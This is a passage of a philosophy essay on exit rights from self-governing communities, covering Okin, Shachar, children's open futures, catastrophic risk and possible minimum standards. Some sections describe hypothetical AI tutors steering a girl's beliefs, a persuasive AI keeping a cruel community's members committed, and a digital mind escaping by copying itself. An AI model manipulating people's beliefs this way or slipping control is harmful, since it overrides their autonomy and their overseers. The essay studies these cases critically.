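In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin answered an earlier version of Kukathas's view, published in 1992. She agreed that the right to leave should override any right of the group, but argued that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry young, and grow up believing that a good woman obeys. A woman who later has reason to leave may have no wage and be unable to imagine herself living any other way.

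Okin thought that men's easier exit also affects women who stay. Leaders have more reason to listen to men if men can leave more easily, much as the city council listened to the nurse only while she could credibly threaten to leave. The group's rules may then shift further in men's favor.

Baccarini and Perhat test Kukathas's view by changing Fatima's story. Meliha lives in a similar village but hates her life and thinks the community's morals are outrageous. She stays only because she doesn't know that other communities exist. Nobody holds her by force, so by Kukathas's standard she is as free as Fatima. Telling her about other places wouldn't be enough, since she would probably die on the journey or arrive without the skills to live decently. The example of the employer doesn't cover her case, because a pay raise leaves your other options as they were, while Meliha's community has made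 hers worse by keeping her ignorant and unskilled.

Some obstacles would remain even if she had money and a ticket. Fagan describes research by Sawitri Saharso on Hindu wives in the Netherlands, who have the same legal right to divorce as other married women there. Even so, divorcing a husband who beats her could cut a wife off from her community, disgrace her parents and destroy her sense of who she is. In *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, a review of Kukathas's book, Fagan calls it "nonsense" to suppose that people can leave as long as the law protects their right to.

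### People who want to stay

Shachar (2000) argues in *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies* that Okin too readily treats women who stay in their cultural groups as victims who can't see what is being done to them. Many of these women value their culture, and some reinterpret its scriptures to improve their position. If their only remedy is to leave, they must choose between their rights and their culture. Shachar also criticizes Kukathas, because most members of these groups were born into them and never chose to join.

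Shachar's (1998) main concern in *Group Identity and Women's Rights in Family Law* is that a policy protecting a minority from the majority can expose the minority's weaker members to harm. She gives the example of Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo tribe in New Mexico who married an outsider in 1941. Their daughter Audrey grew up on the reservation and spoke the tribe's language. The tribe accepted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did, so it refused to make Audrey a member. In 1978 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. The ruling protected the tribe's independence, but a right to leave didn't help Audrey because she wanted to be admitted.

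Shachar distinguishes rules that burden the same group every time, such as a discriminatory family law, from decisions that happen to hurt somebody. A tribe that opens a casino, for example, may harm compulsive gamblers by accident. A floor could target rules of the first kind and leave communities free to make ordinary mistakes.

She would also divide authority between the group and the state. For example, a religious court could decide whether a couple is still married while the general law divides their property. A wife could then keep her faith without ending up destitute. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, adds that scholars have overlooked the state's own part in making these women vulnerable. A framework authority that claims to be neutral could also make members vulnerable if it paid a community's whole income to the elders, because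 it would be helping to decide who can afford to leave.

### Children

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a right to an *open future*. A five-year-old can't choose a religion or a career, but adults can take those choices away before she is old enough to make them. Feinberg thought others should hold such rights in trust for the adult she will become.

*A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats *Yoder*, the case that let Amish parents end their children's schooling after eighth grade, as a test of that right. Justice Douglas used similar reasoning in his partial dissent. He thought that an Amish child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and that leaving school so early could rule this out for good. He joined the majority only in the case of Frieda Yoder, because she had testified that her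 own religious beliefs kept her out of high school.

Asking a child what she wants protects her if she already disagrees with her parents, but it may help little if she has never known another way of life. Frieda had grown up Amish and testified that she wanted to live as the Amish do, just as Fatima would say that she likes her village.

Adults can't keep every option open for a child. A child who spends her afternoons at the piano isn't learning to farm, and one who grows up among many faiths may never have the certainty of someone who has known only one. An Amish childhood also closes off some lives and makes others possible. A more modest rule would require parents to leave a child able to live decently in at least one other community. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* (2006) questions the assumption that education for autonomy must teach pupils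 to choose their beliefs rationally. A school could teach a common language, arithmetic and how outsiders live, without asking pupils to doubt their parents.

Even a modest rule is hard to enforce well. In 2008, after allegations of rape and forced underage marriage, Texas officials removed 439 children and young women from the ranch of a polygamous sect. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* notes that the removal went against some of the women's stated wishes. The officials had good reason to suspect abuse, and a jury later convicted the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, of sexually assaulting two girls. But the Texas Supreme Court ruled soon after the removal that the state hadn't justified taking all the children.

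### Members made never to want to leave

AI could make it much easier to produce people like Fatima. Ramsahoye describes nudging so gradual that people experience their changed beliefs as their own choice. An AI tutor might teach a girl from the age of four, learn which stories move her, and steer her away from doubts before she could put them into words. At 18 she visits the embassy, listens politely to a description of other communities and goes home, so neither education about alternatives nor a free ticket has made any difference.

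Fagan quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that consent doesn't justify an arrangement if the person lacked the capacity or opportunity to do anything else. But every upbringing shapes what people want, so an authority would need some way to tell whether this girl could have left. Four kinds of evidence would help:

- **What would make her go.** Someone who is able to leave can usually name something that would drive her out. If she would stay however badly the community treated her, the fact that she stays is no evidence that it treats her well.
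- **How she came to want this.** The philosopher John Christman proposed, roughly, that a desire is your own if you wouldn't have resisted the process that produced it, had you been paying attention to it. Investigators could show her the tutor's records, including the lessons it chose to weaken her doubts.
- **Whether anybody leaves.** If 1% of adults leave similar communities each year, a community of 300 will still have a year without departures about 5% of the time. In a community of 3,000, the chance is less than one in a trillion, so a year without departures would need explaining.
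- **What she wants after a break.** She could live without the tutor for a few months and then decide again.

None of this is conclusive. A large community that nobody leaves might be a good place to live, and a girl who spends months away might go home because she is lonely. The framework authority should also apply these tests to people who grew up with its own AI tutors. If they did no better, the authority would have little basis for singling out her community.

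### Minds created inside a community

These tests work even less well for *digital minds*, meaning minds that run on computers. Nobody knows whether an AI system can feel anything, but if some can, a community could create many of them and design them to want to serve. Christman's test is meant for someone who could have resisted while her desires were forming, which a mind created with its desires already in place could not have done.

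Leaving is also more complicated for a digital mind. If it escapes by sending a copy of itself to another community, the copy left behind is still at work. The original community would have to stop running that copy, and might still have a hidden backup. Delays are also a problem, because a mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain would experience a one-week wait for a hearing as about 19 years.

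A floor for digital minds would therefore have to limit which minds communities may create, as well as protect those that ask to leave. It might forbid creating minds that are likely to suffer or that can't refuse an order. Enforcing this would mean inspecting software, because a data center running suffering minds looks the same from outside as one running weather forecasts. It would also overrule communities that sincerely believe their machines are tools. The ban would deprive them of useful workers if they are right, but without it, one building might hold more victims than there are people on Earth if they are wrong.

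### Harm that crosses a border

The second ground for a floor is harm to outsiders, which has to mean more than offense at how other people live. One test is whether the victim would have been harmed even without learning of the cause. Mercury in a river poisons people downstream whether or not they know about the factory. People on the next island suffer from dogfights only because they have heard about them, so their distress reflects an external preference.

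The dogs would still have a claim to protection, because they are in pain and can't leave. The authority could ban dogfights for their sake without deciding whether the neighbors' distress counts.

The test gives the wrong answer in some cases. It groups propaganda with upsetting news, because both affect only people who see or hear them, but a message that an AI has designed to deceive is more like a poison. The test errs in the other direction on competition. If one community's machines grow very cheap grain, farmers elsewhere lose income whether or not they know why, but most legal systems don't treat this as a wrong, since customers benefit. A floor would need specific rules for such cases.

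### A hundred chances of disaster

Dangerous technology is the clearest case of harm to outsiders. Suppose there are 100 independent communities, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of releasing something catastrophic, such as an engineered virus. The chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The exponent is 1,000 because 100 communities each have to get through ten years.

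| Communities | Yearly chance for each | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the combined risk over a century below 1%, each of the 100 communities would have to limit its yearly risk to about one in a million.

The 0.1% is only an assumption, and dividing a country doesn't always add risk. If a country with 100 laboratories splits into 100 communities with one laboratory each, and every laboratory stays as careful as before, the total risk is unchanged. The risk rises if communities that had no laboratory build their own, or if small communities can't afford good safety staff.

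Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a black one would by default destroy the civilization that drew it. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a lot of industry. If it had taken only sand and a microwave oven, a few angry people could have destroyed any city.

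Bostrom argues that such an invention would almost certainly devastate the world if three present conditions continued: states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law in secret, there is no effective global government, and people have very varied motives. A world divided among self-governing communities has these features almost by design. One remedy he considers is to have everybody wear a device with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for forbidden activity. He doesn't claim that such an invention is possible, and he doesn't recommend building this system now.

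Better defenses would reduce the need for it. If vaccines, air filters and early warning stopped 90% of releases from becoming catastrophes, the ten-year risk would fall from 63% to about 10%. But defenses may arrive too late, and some weapons may have no good defense.

The authority could also limit its inspections to dangerous capabilities. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check a country's nuclear material, not what its schools teach. Similarly, an authority could monitor the largest data centers and laboratories that make DNA without monitoring how people pray or what they eat. This works if a weapon requires something rare or conspicuous, but it wouldn't stop people who could make one with sand and a microwave.

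A third reply is that a single authority could go wrong everywhere at once. Suppose its inspections prevented 99% of releases, but each year it had some chance of causing an equally bad disaster, perhaps by becoming a tyranny. With the 63% risk, the authority would be worth having only if that chance was below about 9% a year. If each community's yearly risk were only 0.001%, the limit would be about 0.1%. The case for a powerful inspector therefore depends heavily on each community's yearly risk, which nobody knows. A permanent tyranny might also be worse than a pandemic from which people could recover.

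Suppose any authority that decides a question of value has a 20% chance of getting it wrong, for example by wrongly concluding that digital minds can't suffer. If 100 communities decide separately, about 20 will get it wrong, and the rest may notice and try to persuade them. If one authority decides for everyone, there is a 20% chance that the whole world gets it wrong, with no community left to show a better alternative. Uniform rules are therefore easier to defend where one failure can kill people everywhere than where a mistake hurts only people nearby and others can learn from it.

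### Four possible floors

Norton's proposal requires more of communities than Kukathas's. He would let them discriminate and restrict speech, but would require that everyone get an education and that people who leave have some way to support themselves. He would also let the state protect children whose parents refuse them medical care. He fears that without such measures, the result would be what one critic called a "mosaic of tyrannies".

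A minimum set of basic human rights would protect people whether or not they can leave. Baccarini and Perhat use an argument from Brian Barry to answer the objection that such rights are merely Western. Barry points out that people in every period have punished their enemies with much the same things, such as pain, confinement and hunger, which suggests that nearly everyone regards these as bad.

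Governments have agreed to such minimum rules more easily than they have accepted all the terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that most countries, though not the United States, have ratified the UN convention on children's rights, which makes a child's best interests a primary consideration. Santa Clara University's *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* reports that countries had attached more reservations to the UN convention on women's rights than to any other human rights treaty. Several, including India, Israel and Morocco, used reservations to opt out of equal rights in marriage and divorce. Shachar expects the most systematic harm to women in this area, family law.

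Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose minimum standards for AI systems rather than for communities. An AI should aim to be competent, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Communities could adapt its language, its customs and its advice on real trade-offs, such as the one between economic growth and conservation. Kazeev and Phan accept that this means overruling many people. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Their AI wouldn't help anyone pay a bribe, even where bribery is common.

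Kazeev and Phan argue that their floor is more than one culture's preference because each part of it can be checked against something other than public opinion. The accuracy of a statement can be checked against the facts, for example, and the competence of advice against its results. But they let communities decide disputes that no such check can settle, including whether heretics deserve pain. An AI could describe the punishment truthfully, carry it out competently and apply the law predictably to every heretic. Kazeev and Phan also expect their floor to keep AI from endorsing domestic violence or caste segregation, but requiring accuracy and honesty rules out only false arguments for these practices.

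Their floor would still help people who might want to leave. An honest AI couldn't tell Meliha that there is nowhere else to live, even if it expected that belief to make her happier. If local law forbade it to discuss other communities, it should tell her about the restriction wherever the law allowed, so that she would at least know information was being withheld.

| Floor | Who is protected | Who is overruled | Who enforces it |
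|---|---|---|---|
| Exit only | Adults who want to leave and can manage by themselves | Leaders who hold members by force | An authority that keeps borders open |
| Exit plus education | Also people who could leave if they knew how | Parents who want to keep the outside world from their children | Outside teachers and school inspectors |
| Basic human rights | Everybody inside, including babies, but digital minds only if the authority counts them | Communities that practice forced marriage or violent punishment | Courts that can act inside a community |
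| Kazeev and Phan's standard | Anyone who relies on an AI's answers | People who want AI to flatter, deceive or help with corruption | Developers, auditors and AI safety institutes |

A right to leave is not enough to protect conscience, which is Kukathas's own aim, because Meliha still has to live in a way her conscience condemns. Education helps her but not a baby, so people who can't leave must have some protection from serious harm. None of the four floors is designed to prevent catastrophes, so each would need a separate rule on dangerous technology.

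### A community loyal to cruelty

Audrey Tang's plan for small local AI systems would let each community write its AI's rules in plain language and change them as its values change. A reader raised the hard case of a community that wants as much suffering as possible within its territory and builds assembly lines for slaughter and execution. Its AI is so persuasive that all its human members stay committed to these values and never want to change the AI's rules, though they could at any time.

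The reader asks whether other communities' AIs may destroy the cruel community's AI and take over. If not, may they send messages across the community's closed border, refuse to sell it materials its AI needs, or block sunlight from its solar panels? If they may, could the cruel community do the same to them?

If the right to leave were the only rule binding everyone, outsiders could only keep a way out open. If education were also required, they could send in a teacher, whom the members would probably ignore. If human rights were binding, outsiders could stop the executions.

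A large difference in values can't by itself justify one community intervening in another, because it would equally justify a cruel community intervening in a gentle one. A rule that permits intervention only to protect victims who can't leave avoids this problem, because a gentle community has no such victims. The cruel community could falsely claim that it does, however, so somebody impartial would have to check.

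The judge could be wrong, which is a reason to begin with measures that would do little damage if mistaken. The authority could free the people awaiting execution, switch off the AI for several months and then ask the members again what they want. If the community turned out to be only strange, the authority could switch the AI back on. Blocking the sunlight might starve the prisoners first, and replacing the AI with another community's might only give the members a different set of implanted values.

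Some members might still want the executions after a year without the AI. The authority should stop the executions anyway, and it should admit that it is overruling those members instead of claiming that, deep down, they agree.
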